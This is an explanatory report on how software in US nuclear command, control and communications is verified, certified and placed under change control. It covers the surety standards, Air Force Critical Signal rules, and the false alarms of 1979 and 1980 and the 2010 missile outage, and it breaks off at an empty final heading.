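# Assurance, certification and change control of software in nuclear command, control and communications systems

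## What does nuclear command and control software do, and what must its assurance guarantee?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, computers, people and procedures a state uses to warn, direct and control its nuclear forces. In the United States, only the President may order the use of a nuclear weapon. NC3 is meant to give the President trustworthy information about a possible attack, carry any decision to the forces, and keep anyone else from using the weapons. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts the number of components at more than 250, including early warning satellites and radars, fixed and mobile command posts, land lines, radios, and the terminals aboard the vehicles that carry the weapons.

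Nobody designed NC3 as a single system. In the 1950s an air defense system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, linked its control centers through one of the first computer networks, and the military added other parts piecemeal over the following decades. The last large upgrade came in the 1980s. Another is under way, and the Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Part of that work replaces analog equipment with digital equipment, so more of the system's behavior will depend on software. Assurance is the work of building justified confidence in that software.

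### Five functions

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of US nuclear policy, names five essential functions of nuclear command, control and communications. Official documents tend to describe functions more than individual programs, so most examples here are kinds of software rather than named products.

- Detection, warning and attack characterization. Satellites pick up the heat of a launch, radars track the missile in flight, and software combines their reports into a picture that an officer can judge. The Space Force is building one such ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), for its next missile warning satellites.
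- Adaptive nuclear planning. Planning software helps match weapons to targets and revise the match as circumstances change.
- Decision-making conferencing. Software in a secure voice terminal connects the President with senior advisers and commanders, and encrypts the call.
- Receiving and executing presidential orders. An order travels as an emergency action message, an encrypted directive. Software in a bomber or a launch control center turns the incoming signal back into a message for the crew.
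- Management and direction of forces. A database might record which missiles, aircraft and crews are ready, and where they are.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* sets out the arithmetic behind the planning function. Planners multiply the reliability of the weapon system, its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, and its chance of getting through defenses. The product is the probability of arrival. Multiplying that by the probability of damage on arrival gives the damage expectancy. With invented values of 0.9 for each of the first three factors and 0.8 for damage, the damage expectancy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58 percent. A program that got one factor wrong would mislead the President about what an option could achieve, though it would not launch a weapon.

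That chapter also has an older list of five functions, which describes much the same work under different names: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Cortino and Murphy still use this list, and add that the functions will blur together in a crisis. That seems right, because a commander's advice in a conference depends on the warning display, and the available options depend on the readiness database.

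The consequences of a software error depend on where it occurs. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) recounts two false warnings of Soviet attack, one caused by a training tape in 1979 and the other by a failed computer chip in 1980. Both put nuclear forces on higher alert. Neither fault affected a weapon directly, so the danger was that people might make decisions based on bad information. A fault in software next to the weapon could bypass human decision altogether.

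### Always and never

The whole system must meet two requirements. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other circumstances. Hays calls the "always" requirement positive control and the "never" requirement negative control. To meet the first, the network must deliver an order even after an attack has destroyed command posts and cut links. The second rules out both accidents and unauthorized launches.

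The Department of Energy supplies the warheads. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) sets requirements against the corresponding failures, which it calls "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use". A weapon that nobody can use cannot be misused, but it would fail the second requirement.

A design choice can serve one demand at the expense of the other. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), usually cited as DAFMAN 91-119, gives an example, though it does so to make a different point. Suppose an aircrew has given prearm consent, the reversible first step in using a weapon, and then withdraws it. If the main processor has failed in the meantime, the withdrawal may not reach the weapon. The manual suggests placing a small separate device between the processor and the functions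 that ready the weapon. The processor sends the device a regular "keep alive" message, and if the messages stop for a set time, the device switches those functions off.

A processor failure now leaves the weapon safe, but it also cancels consent that the crew never withdrew, so a brief fault could disable a weapon that the President had properly ordered into use. The designer has to choose how long the device waits before making the weapon safe. A longer wait prevents harmless interruptions from disabling the weapon, but leaves it ready for longer after a real failure. Better hardware makes both problems rarer, but no waiting time removes both.

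The Air Force maintains in the manual that safety and reliability only appear to be at odds, and that none of its requirements reduces the reliability of the weapon system. The keep-alive device does not strictly contradict this, because it is optional. The claim also depends heavily on how the Air Force defines safety. If an order to arm fails to reach the weapon, the Air Force generally counts that as a loss of reliability rather than safety, but it counts a failure to deliver the withdrawal of an order as a safety failure. A nuclear safety certificate is therefore mainly evidence about "never", and evidence about "always" has to come largely from elsewhere, such as the exercises, tests and analysis that the Department of Defense uses to evaluate NC3 performance.

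### The four surety standards

Nuclear surety is the US term for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Four short standards form its core. The current text is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), or DoD Instruction 3150.02, which took effect on December 17, 2024. It replaced Directive 3150.02, the document that the Air Force manual cites. In plain words, the department must have positive measures (design features, safeguards and procedures) to prevent:

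1. a nuclear explosion from a weapon that is in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned in an emergency;
2. deliberate pre-arming, arming, launch or release of a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launch or release.

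The reference to digital means is new. The older wording, which the Air Force manual reproduces, called only for "adequate security" and pointed to a separate security directive. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The department changed them because it relies increasingly on digital technology as it replaces Cold War systems. Its definition of digital means covers access through hardware, firmware, software and interfaces, so tampering with code now plainly falls under a surety standard.

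The older wording probably still governs daily work, more than a year and a half after the new wording was announced. Under the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department publishes implementing documents and the military services revise their own. The main implementing manual, DoDM 3150.02, dates from 2014. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of such manuals, still showed that text, last changed in May 2021. (Department of War has been a secondary title for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) The Air Force last changed its manual in August 2022.

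The four standards concern the "never" requirement. The "always" requirement appears in the department's definition of surety, which also covers avoiding any "degradation of weapon effectiveness". The standards are weaker than they seem, because the department defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. The instruction contains no figure for how small the remaining possibility must be, so somebody has to judge when the evidence is good enough, either in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use) or less explicitly.

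### Who checks, who approves, who keeps the record

Verification is checking, by test, demonstration, inspection or analysis, that software meets its requirements. Certification is a responsible authority's formal decision that the software can safely perform its nuclear functions. Configuration control is recording exactly which software, tools and settings the authority approved, and preventing anyone from changing them without approval. Verification and certification both depend on configuration control, because test results apply only to the program that was tested, and changing even one line makes it a different program.

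The Department of Defense requires formal certification of software, along with procedures, people, equipment, facilities and organizations, before they take part in nuclear operations. The military departments do the certifying. In the Air Force, a government office called the system program office manages each weapon system and is responsible for its compliance. The program office designates the developer, which writes the software. When the Air Force Safety Center requires it, the program office also designates a Verification Organization, independent of the developer, to check the software for nuclear safety.

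One office therefore chooses both the organization that builds the software and the one that checks it. The Safety Center limits that office's control. Its Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch decides which requirements apply, must agree that the Verification Organization is independent, and rules on compliance. A favorable finding from the branch is called the Nuclear Safety Design Certification. The checks focus on Critical Signals, the actions or messages that help ready a weapon for use or return it to a safe state.

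Unlike the similarly named Safety Center, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center buys, sustains and modernizes nuclear systems, including many NC3 systems. It also manages the Air Force's Nuclear Certification Program, according to *AFNWC celebrates 20 years of innovation, integration* (Malone, 2026). Its certification division is the point of contact for the Master Nuclear Certification List, the register in which safety-certified software components should appear. Since 2015 the center has had a directorate to unify oversight of NC3 across the service, and that directorate pushed the Air Force to designate NC3 as a weapon system. In January 2026 the Air Force created a separate acquisition portfolio for NC3 under Scott Hardiman, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

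The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies software for the keys, codes and algorithms in equipment that it provides. It also works with the military departments and the Department of Energy to analyze vulnerabilities in the software, firmware and hardware of nuclear weapon systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, shares responsibility for surety with the Department of Defense, and the Department of Energy qualifies the software in the equipment that it supplies. The Department of the Air Force accepts these approvals without repeating the work, but only if the operating and development environments are identical to those in which the other agency qualified the software. Development environments include the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler, so the same code must be evaluated again if it runs on a different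 processor.

US Strategic Command is responsible for strategic deterrence, which makes it the main customer for NC3 systems. In July 2018, the Department of Defense made its commander the lead for the whole NC3 enterprise, with a larger role in operating the system, setting its requirements and integrating its parts. Even so, Hays argues that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organizations. Responsibility for software is clearly divided, since the command that shapes the requirements, the office that manages the program and the branch that certifies the code have different reporting chains.

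### What the public can read

The titles of the governing documents are mostly public, but many of the texts are not. The Department of Defense classifies its directive on nuclear command and control, safety and security. It also classifies its instructions on controlling the use of nuclear weapons and on securing nuclear command communications, and its manual on the physical security of command facilities. Presidential directives are the authoritative source of NC3 requirements, and the one the surety instruction cites, Presidential Policy Directive 35 of 2015, is classified. The four public standards protect weapons and weapon systems. The instruction refers to the classified directive for the safety, security and control of nuclear command and control itself. An outsider can therefore learn in some detail how the Air Force certifies code, but cannot read the full requirements for the network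 around it.

DAFMAN 91-119, a 60-page Air Force manual with no restrictions on release, is the main exception to the secrecy around this software. It covers roles, coding rules, types of verification and the handling of changes. Public accounts of the subject therefore draw mostly on Air Force rules. The manual applies to Air Force systems, but the Department of Defense requires every military department to establish surety criteria for its own nuclear weapon systems, so the Navy, which operates missile submarines, must have criteria too. The Navy's rules may be stricter than the Air Force's, looser or the same.

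## Which software needs nuclear safety certification?

Under Air Force rules, software generally needs nuclear safety certification if it helps ready a nuclear weapon for use, helps make one safe, or could interfere with either. In DAFMAN 91-119, the Department of the Air Force applies its criteria to five groups of software:

- software that receives, stores, processes or transmits data used to target, authorize, prearm, launch, release, arm or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe;
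- programmable and custom-built chips that do the same work;
- software written specifically to control essential facility systems, which are systems within a facility that directly affect the four surety standards;
- software that tests the connection between a delivery vehicle and its warhead, or tests critical parts before they go into the weapon system;
- software that exchanges data with anything in the other four groups.

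Software listed only because it exchanges data with other listed software may need no more than retesting after a change. "Software" here includes scripts, configuration files and data files that affect how the weapon system operates, so editing one number in a configuration file can count as a software change.

The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the parent instruction to the manual, also requires certification of any item whose failure or misuse could weaken an operator's ability to monitor the weapon or command it to a safe state. The Safety Center decides unclear cases. The instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, its means of delivery, and the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures and people. Most warning and communications software falls outside that definition.

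The rules on which software needs certification may change with the rewrite of DAFMAN 91-119. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that the Safety Center brought together more than 80 experts for three days to rewrite the manual. A photo caption, the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), dates the meeting to June 2025 and gives 2025 as the expected publication year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the old text.

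### Critical Signals

The strictest rules apply to software that can affect a Critical Signal. Such a signal deliberately helps to activate a critical function, meaning one that readies a nuclear weapon for use, or to disable one for the sake of safety. Its path starts with human intent, the deliberate act of an authorized person, and ends at the equipment that performs the function. The Air Force recognizes seven types:

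- **Authorize.** An operator enters a code into a permissive action link, a device that blocks arming or launch until it receives the right code, or uses a similar mechanism.
- **Prearm.** The crew gives its first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) has a plainer account: the signal tells the weapon that its operators want a nuclear detonation. A prearmed weapon will arm once it receives the proper further stimuli.
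- **Launch.** The rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon ignite.
- **Release.** The weapon separates from its aircraft.
- **Arm.** The weapon enters a state in which a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system.
- **Navigation Validation.** The weapon system confirms the location of the target before it enables the fuze. The targeting data also have the protection of a Critical Signal.
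- **Safing Command.** The weapon system or an operator puts the weapon into a state in which even the final irreversible action would not cause a nuclear detonation.

The weapon system should send a Safing Command when a person withdraws consent, when it detects a failure that could affect Critical Signals, or when circumstances change so that a detonation would violate human intent. The system may therefore send this command without waiting for a person to act. The Air Force reconciles this with its rule about human intent by treating the intent to make a weapon safe as implicit.

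Software is so important to nuclear safety because of how newer weapons receive commands. In older designs, a high-energy electrical signal operates a critical function, so safety depends on keeping that energy away from the weapon. The Air Force calls this energy control. With information control, a uniquely coded data pattern gives the command, so safety depends on what can produce or alter that pattern. Many fielded systems use information control or a mixture of the two. In 1994, the design rules for software took up only a few pages of the general manual on weapon system safety.

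That general manual, DAFMAN 91-118, is now the companion volume for hardware. It limits the probability that a fault will accidentally trigger a critical function (Department of the Air Force, 2023). In normal conditions, the chance of an inadvertent prearm signal must be below one in a million per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime. For an inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile, the limit is one in a trillion per missile. For accidentally dropping a weapon, it is one in a million per weapon station over the system's lifetime while the release system is locked, and one in a thousand each time the crew unlocks it. These limits cover hardware and software faults anywhere in the weapon system. The table that lists them has no limit for a Safing Command that fails to arrive.

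### The impact test

A Critical Signal may pass through many processors, data lines and programs, and most of them may be unable to do anything dangerous with it. The Air Force therefore asks whether a component has an "impact" on the signal. It does if either of these is true:

1. Its designers gave it the ability to interpret what the signal means.
2. It could alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or keeps the system from returning to a safe state. This does not count if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid. The receiver should also be able to verify where the signal came from.

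Nuclear critical software is software that can have such an impact, or that can prevent the transmission of a Safing Command.

A component that only carries an encrypted signal does not meet either condition. Without the key, it cannot distinguish a prearm signal from other data. It could corrupt the message, but the receiver would reject the result and the weapon would stay as it was. The exemption depends as much on the receiver's checks as on encryption, because some encryption methods hide a message without revealing that somebody has changed it.

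### Tracing a prearm signal

Suppose an aircraft carries one nuclear bomb, and a crew member moves a switch to give prearm consent. The design below is invented and much simpler than a real one. For instance, a multi-crew aircraft needs separate consent controls for different crew members.

1. **Crew switch.** Moving the switch is the act of human intent. The switch contains no software, so only the hardware criteria apply to it.
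2. **Switch reader.** A small processor detects the position of the switch and creates a message meaning "prearm". It encrypts the message and attaches a code that lets the receiver check the sender and the contents. This software is nuclear critical, because it interprets the crew's action and initiates the signal. A fault here could produce a prearm message that nobody requested.
3. **Format converter.** This component repackages the encrypted message for the next part of the aircraft. It has no key, and the receiver would detect any alteration. Its software is not nuclear critical.
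4. **Data bus.** Several devices share this line, and software in a bus controller decides when each may transmit. The controller handles the message without being able to read it or change it unnoticed, so its software is not nuclear critical either. That would change if the controller could send a message of its own that the receiver would accept as coming from the switch reader.
5. **Weapon interface.** This component decrypts the message, checks it, confirms that the other conditions for prearming hold, and sends the weapon its prearm signal. Its software is nuclear critical, because it interprets the message and generates the signal that the weapon obeys.

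If the designer removed the encryption and the checks, the format converter would become nuclear critical even though its code had not changed. A fault in the converter could then turn "no consent" into "prearm", and the weapon interface would act on it. A reviewer therefore cannot classify a program by reading its code alone.

Sharing memory can also increase the amount of software that needs certification. If a programmer placed a cockpit lighting routine in the same memory partition as the switch reader, the routine would need the same strict verification, because a fault in it could overwrite the switch reader's data. Designers can avoid this by using separate processors or an operating system that strictly divides the memory. Using separate cores of one processor is not generally enough, because the cores can usually access the same memory.

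Software that is not nuclear critical can still need certification. If a developer wrote the converter's software specifically for this weapon system, the software should go through a less strict independent check, and the Air Force should then certify it.

The converter is harder to classify when the crew member switches consent off again. It still cannot forge or read the message, but it could lose the message. Nuclear critical software includes anything that can prevent a Safing Command, so on a literal reading the converter is nuclear critical if it carries one. The Air Force's guidelines for choosing a type of verification suggest otherwise. They require the strictest check for components that initiate, impact or validate a Critical Signal, and the lighter one for purpose-built components that only pass on Critical Signals or Safing Commands. The Air Force probably intends the lighter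 check for a converter that only passes on messages, but the published text does not settle the matter. The keep-alive device from the Air Force's example would reduce the risk of losing the message.

### Critical Signal analysis

The program office has to do this kind of tracing for every Critical Signal in the weapon system. Its Critical Signal analysis must contain:

- the flow of each signal from human intent to the activation of the critical function;
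- every component along the way;
- the effect that each component could have on the signal;
- the mechanisms that protect the signal.

For the hypothetical converter, the entry might read: "The converter carries the prearm signal. It could delay or lose the signal but could not alter it unnoticed. Encryption and the weapon interface's checks protect the signal."

The office submits the analysis with the Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which starts the certification process, and again with the Nuclear Surety Evaluation, the file of analysis and test results that supports the certification request. It must do so whenever either document covers a component on a Critical Signal path or one that interfaces with such a component. The analysis should also refer to any navigation components that matter for Navigation Validation and any paths that carry Safing Commands. It must be detailed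 enough to show which Critical Signals a software update might affect.

A good analysis saves work later because, when someone proposes a change to the converter, the program office can see at once which signals pass through it and what protects them. But a component missing from the trace might not get the scrutiny it needs. The Air Force expects program offices to design systems so that the components that affect Critical Signals need as few updates as possible.

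### What the Air Force leaves out

**Aircraft mission planning software** does not need this certification, even though it may help prepare targeting data. The Air Force reasons that human intent begins when an operator enters the data into the weapon system, so the planning software runs before the Critical Signal exists. This reasoning relies heavily on the operator. If the program calculated the wrong coordinates and the operator entered them as given, the certified software would protect the wrong coordinates. The software that carries the data within the aircraft should have an independent check.

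The exclusion mentions only aircraft. Assuming that it also covers missiles would be risky, because the parent instruction classifies the targeting of a ground-launched weapon system as critical in its own right.

**Some commercial facility software** is exempt from both the criteria and independent verification. It can qualify in any of three ways:

- It is built into a commercial product that the facility uses as the manufacturer designed it. The software must be the same in every identical unit, and nobody can modify it without the manufacturer's authorization.
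- It has been on the market for at least five years under a commercial or common open source license, and the facility uses it as its design intended.
- The Safety Center determines that its failure could not harm safety as the four surety standards define it, and other features of the design protect the facility system from such a failure.

Five years of sales are evidence that a product is mature, but not that it is suitable for a building containing nuclear weapons. The program office should therefore analyze the suitability of any software it excludes from certification because of its age. In the Nuclear Surety Evaluation, it should describe the software excluded by any of the three routes and explain why, so the certifiers know what has been left out.

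**Software from other agencies** (the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy) is exempt from certification only while its environments stay identical to those originally approved. For Energy Department software, the operating environment includes the normal and credible abnormal conditions a weapon might meet between storage and its target. If the Air Force runs such software on hardware it maintains and qualifies itself, the program office must begin certification and should use analysis to show whether the environments match.

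The rules are this strict because a program can behave differently when the hardware or software around it changes. A faster processor may change the order of two events, and a different compiler may translate the same source code into different machine instructions.

Even while the exemption holds, certified Air Force software must validate incoming data from the other agencies' equipment down to the individual bit.

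**Compilers and other development tools** do not need certification either, but the Air Force restricts which ones developers may use and how they obtain them.

### Why a lost launch signal is not a safety failure

The Air Force counts a lost order as a reliability problem and a lost cancellation as a safety problem, so the same fault can be either, depending on the weapon's state when it occurs. If the switch reader in the invented aircraft crashes just before the crew member gives prearm consent, the weapon stays safe, but the crew cannot carry out its mission.

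Now suppose that the same software crashes a minute later, after the weapon has prearmed. The crew member withdraws consent, but the message does not get through, so the weapon remains ready for a use that nobody now intends. The software must be able to cancel until launch or release, the final irreversible action.

Knowing the weapon's state is also part of safety. The parent instruction defines a safe state as one in which both the system's current state and how the system reached it can be proved. A weapon in an unknown state does not meet that definition, even if nothing dangerous has happened. For ground-launched missiles, the hardware manual therefore forbids designers to treat the absence of an "arm" signal as a "safe" signal, or the reverse. The signal may be absent because an operator has withdrawn the command or because a wire has broken. On aircraft, if prearm consent is lost,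 any prearming or release in progress must pause, and release must remain blocked until the crew restores consent.

The distinction also affects how fast the software has to be. The Air Force does not treat how quickly a system processes a launch or prearm signal as a safety concern, so slow processing would not by itself prevent certification. But software that cancels a Critical Signal or issues a Safing Command must meet its response times even under worst-case conditions, and must give Safing Commands priority over every other type of message.

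## How is warning and communications software assured?

Software for warning, conferencing, planning and communications mostly falls outside nuclear safety certification, but several authorities apply other rules to it. These rules mainly concern whether the software works when needed and whether an outsider could interfere with it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) publicly sets out many of these duties, but some have probably moved since 2018, when the commander of Strategic Command took the lead for the whole NC3 enterprise. The Department of Defense's newer *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) System* (2015) might settle the matter, but it is available only to authorized users on a classified network.

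### The rules outside nuclear safety certification

The missile warning network, officially the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system, has the tightest change control in the charter. Strategic Command must approve every addition or change to hardware or software in the network or connected to it. It shares that decision with the commander of the US element of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that warns both governments of an attack. Strategic Command then certifies the change and can withdraw certification. It also tests the network from end to end each year.

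*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Peter Hayes, 2026; not the Hays cited earlier) describes how Strategic Command ran this network in 2011. The instruction, which may have changed since, required strategic warning to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" and used configuration control boards to prevent uncoordinated changes.

These goals conflict. A more sensitive detection program misses fewer launches but raises more false alarms, and no setting eliminates false alarms. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warning, but strategic warning can tolerate much less error.

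Emergency action messages carry the President's orders. The Joint Staff's director for operations certifies any new system that distributes them, and any existing system that undergoes "a significant modification". The charter does not define "significant", so a small change to this software might not need a new certificate, whereas any change to the warning network needs approval. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the system engineer for NC3, reviews the test results and recommends a decision.

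**Performance criteria and operational tests** cover the system as a whole. The Joint Staff publishes technical criteria in a separate instruction, and the system engineer analyzes whether existing and planned systems meet them. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists some of the known tests, including simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. The measured performance is classified.

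The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for **cryptography and communications security**. It certifies the cryptographic software in equipment it provides, analyzes how someone might take over or exploit the network, reviews the countermeasures, helps test them and produces the keys.

**Cybersecurity authorization** is a general requirement for Defense Department computer systems. A designated official reviews the security evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk of running the system. An authorized system can therefore still have known weaknesses.

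| Requirement | Who decides or checks | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of changes to the warning network | Strategic Command and NORAD's US element | Accuracy and availability |
| Certification of systems that distribute emergency action messages | Joint Staff | Availability |
| Performance criteria and operational tests | Joint Staff, system engineer, commands | Availability |
| Cryptographic certification and communications security | NSA | Security |
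| Cybersecurity authorization | Designated official | Security, and availability under attack |

None of these is a nuclear safety requirement in the Air Force's sense, but they concern "never" as well as "always". Cryptography helps keep out forged orders, and the charter requires that improvements to the system ensure that forces take only the action the President intended. The accuracy of warnings is harder to classify, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 illustrate.

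### November 1979: test data on a live system

On November 9, 1979, the displays at NORAD's command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's White House cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the warning satellites did not confirm the attack. Officers on an emergency conference call judged the warning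 false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

By then, ten fighters had taken off because of the false data. The President's emergency airborne command post had also taken off, without the President. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces went on higher alert, which contradicts Hays's account of the 1979 alarm.

The exact cause remains uncertain. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), calls that a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated, and was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

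NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds, so NORAD tested software on the live system. After the alarm, Brown prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. NORAD then set up a separate test center in Colorado Springs. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress by what is now the Government Accountability Office, put the center's cost at $16 million. It concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, because software was no longer tested on the live system.

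A physically separate computer has no route to the live displays, so it is a stronger remedy than a coordination rule that people must follow every time.

### June 1980: a faulty chip and a message without enough checks

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to other command posts to check its lines to them. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer prepared them for transmission. In the spring of 1980, it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

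The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents:

- **May 28.** Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began to investigate.
- **June 3.** The display showed 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. The Pentagon's display began to show missiles about ten minutes later, including 220 that had supposedly already landed. The alert ended after about 33 minutes.
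- **June 6.** The display showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes.

The third incident, on June 6, happened while NORAD was trying to find the cause of the second. According to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), NORAD ran the system in the same configuration as on June 3, hoping to reproduce the error. The error recurred and again reached the other command posts. The separate test center did not open until that September. NORAD had also changed a program after June 3 to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the June 6 error. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

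Officers recognized that the data were false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and displays at different command posts showed different numbers. The officers also telephoned one another. But NORAD could not see the messages it was sending, because its own displays received their data by another route, so Strategic Air Command's screens showed an attack that did not appear on NORAD's.

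Investigators blamed an integrated circuit in the multiplexer, a chip that newspapers said cost 46 cents. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. GAO put more weight on the lack of software checks on outgoing messages. GAO's diagnosis is more useful because a good check can catch a wrong number whether a chip, a cable or a programming error produced it.

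NORAD changed the system in several ways:

- It replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary line-test messages, so a corrupted filler message would no longer look like an attack report with the wrong number in it.
- It added programs that followed each message through preparation and compared what went out with what had come in.
- It installed a display of outgoing messages and an alarm for any active missile warning.
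- It added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from the contents of a message that lets the receiver detect most accidental changes.

A check value can reveal only changes made after it is calculated. Suppose the warning computer produces the count "000" and calculates a check value from it. If the multiplexer then changes the count to "200", the value no longer matches and the receiver can reject the message. But if the multiplexer calculates the value after changing the count, the two match and the wrong message passes. NORAD therefore also needed to compare the output with the original input.

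The multiplexer did much the same job as the format converter in the hypothetical aircraft. That converter became nuclear critical once it could alter a signal unnoticed. The public charter for NC3 has no equivalent of the Air Force's impact test to apply to a component that can turn "no missiles" into "200 missiles", though the classified rules may include one.

### October 2010: fifty missiles out of contact

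On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the Minuteman III force. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, gives the duration as nearly 45 minutes. Later reports give slightly different durations.

Five launch control centers shared a network with the missiles and took turns sending electronic queries about each missile's condition. One center transmitted in the wrong time slot, so the queries fell out of sequence and blocked one another. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared this to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

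In *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force*, Burns (2013) quotes an Air Force investigation that traced the fault to a replacement circuit card sitting an eighth of an inch out of place. Good code in the other centers could not compensate for one center that did not keep to the timetable.

There was little danger of the kind of escalation risked in 1979 and 1980, because nobody received a false report of an attack. Crews isolated the fault and restored normal operations. Security forces spent several hours checking all 50 launch sites. Officials said an airborne control center could have launched the missiles if the President had ordered it.

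The investigators found that the same problem had occurred in 1998 and that the Air Force had never adopted some of the recommendations from that incident. One recommended technique was to lay a straightedge across the circuit cards after replacing any, to check that they were level. The 2010 report said this might have prevented the outage completely. Roosevelt's *Command Closes In On Root Cause of October Nuke Incident* reported that the Air Force also charged an Operations Review Board with examining the incident. The published accounts describe these recommendations more clearly than any permanent changes that followed.

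Officials said the incident was not a significant breach of nuclear security. But John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, told a panel that it revealed "a very serious reliability issue", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In about 300 shifts, he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times, a much smaller problem than losing contact with a whole squadron at once.

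The two descriptions are compatible, but the outage affected more than reliability. The crews could not monitor their missiles, and the Air Force treats monitoring as part of safety, so the launch control network probably falls within the certification boundary, unlike the warning computers of 1979 and 1980. Certifying the software would not by itself ensure that a technician inserted a card fully.

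### The state of modernization

The Space Force has begun to put new missile warning software into service. *Space Force announces Operational Acceptance for SBIRS missile-warning system* (Daigle, 2025) reported that the service accepted a new ground system for its current warning satellites on April 25, 2025. The system is supposed to keep warning available even when an enemy tries to disrupt it. The Space Force accepted the second delivery of the FORGE ground system on September 23, 2025, according to its developer, SciTec (2025).

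The Space Force holds prototype competitions for FORGE's components instead of buying it all in one delivery from one supplier. This may make a weak component easier to replace, but it also requires testing the connections between programs from different suppliers. If the 2007 rules still apply, Strategic Command must approve and certify each new delivery before it joins the warning network.

NORAD's experience with its 427M system in the 1970s shows the risk of dividing up development. The system eventually had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared responsibility for it, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. A 1977 Air Force review found that attempts to integrate the separately developed parts were inadequate.

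The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had also required NORAD to use standard military computers that were not designed for real-time work. NORAD's programmers had to compensate with more complicated code, which used nearly a quarter of the software budget. NORAD postponed 49 missile warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. The program ran about five years late. GAO blamed divided management and unsuitable equipment for the delay, but not for the false alarms.

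The other problems remained after the false alarms were fixed. GAO (1985) told Congress that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that its central command post would not have an uninterruptible power supply until November 1985.

The public can follow some of the current program's deliveries but has much less evidence of their quality. An announcement that the Space Force has accepted a system does not reveal how many defects testers found, how often the software raises false alarms or how it performs under attack. The Nautilus Institute argues that modernized NC3 needs new measures of software quality and of performance during cyberattacks, and says the methods for assessing these remain opaque. The Space Force's use of the new software is therefore weak public evidence that it is more reliable than the old.

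### Can a false warning be as dangerous as a false command?

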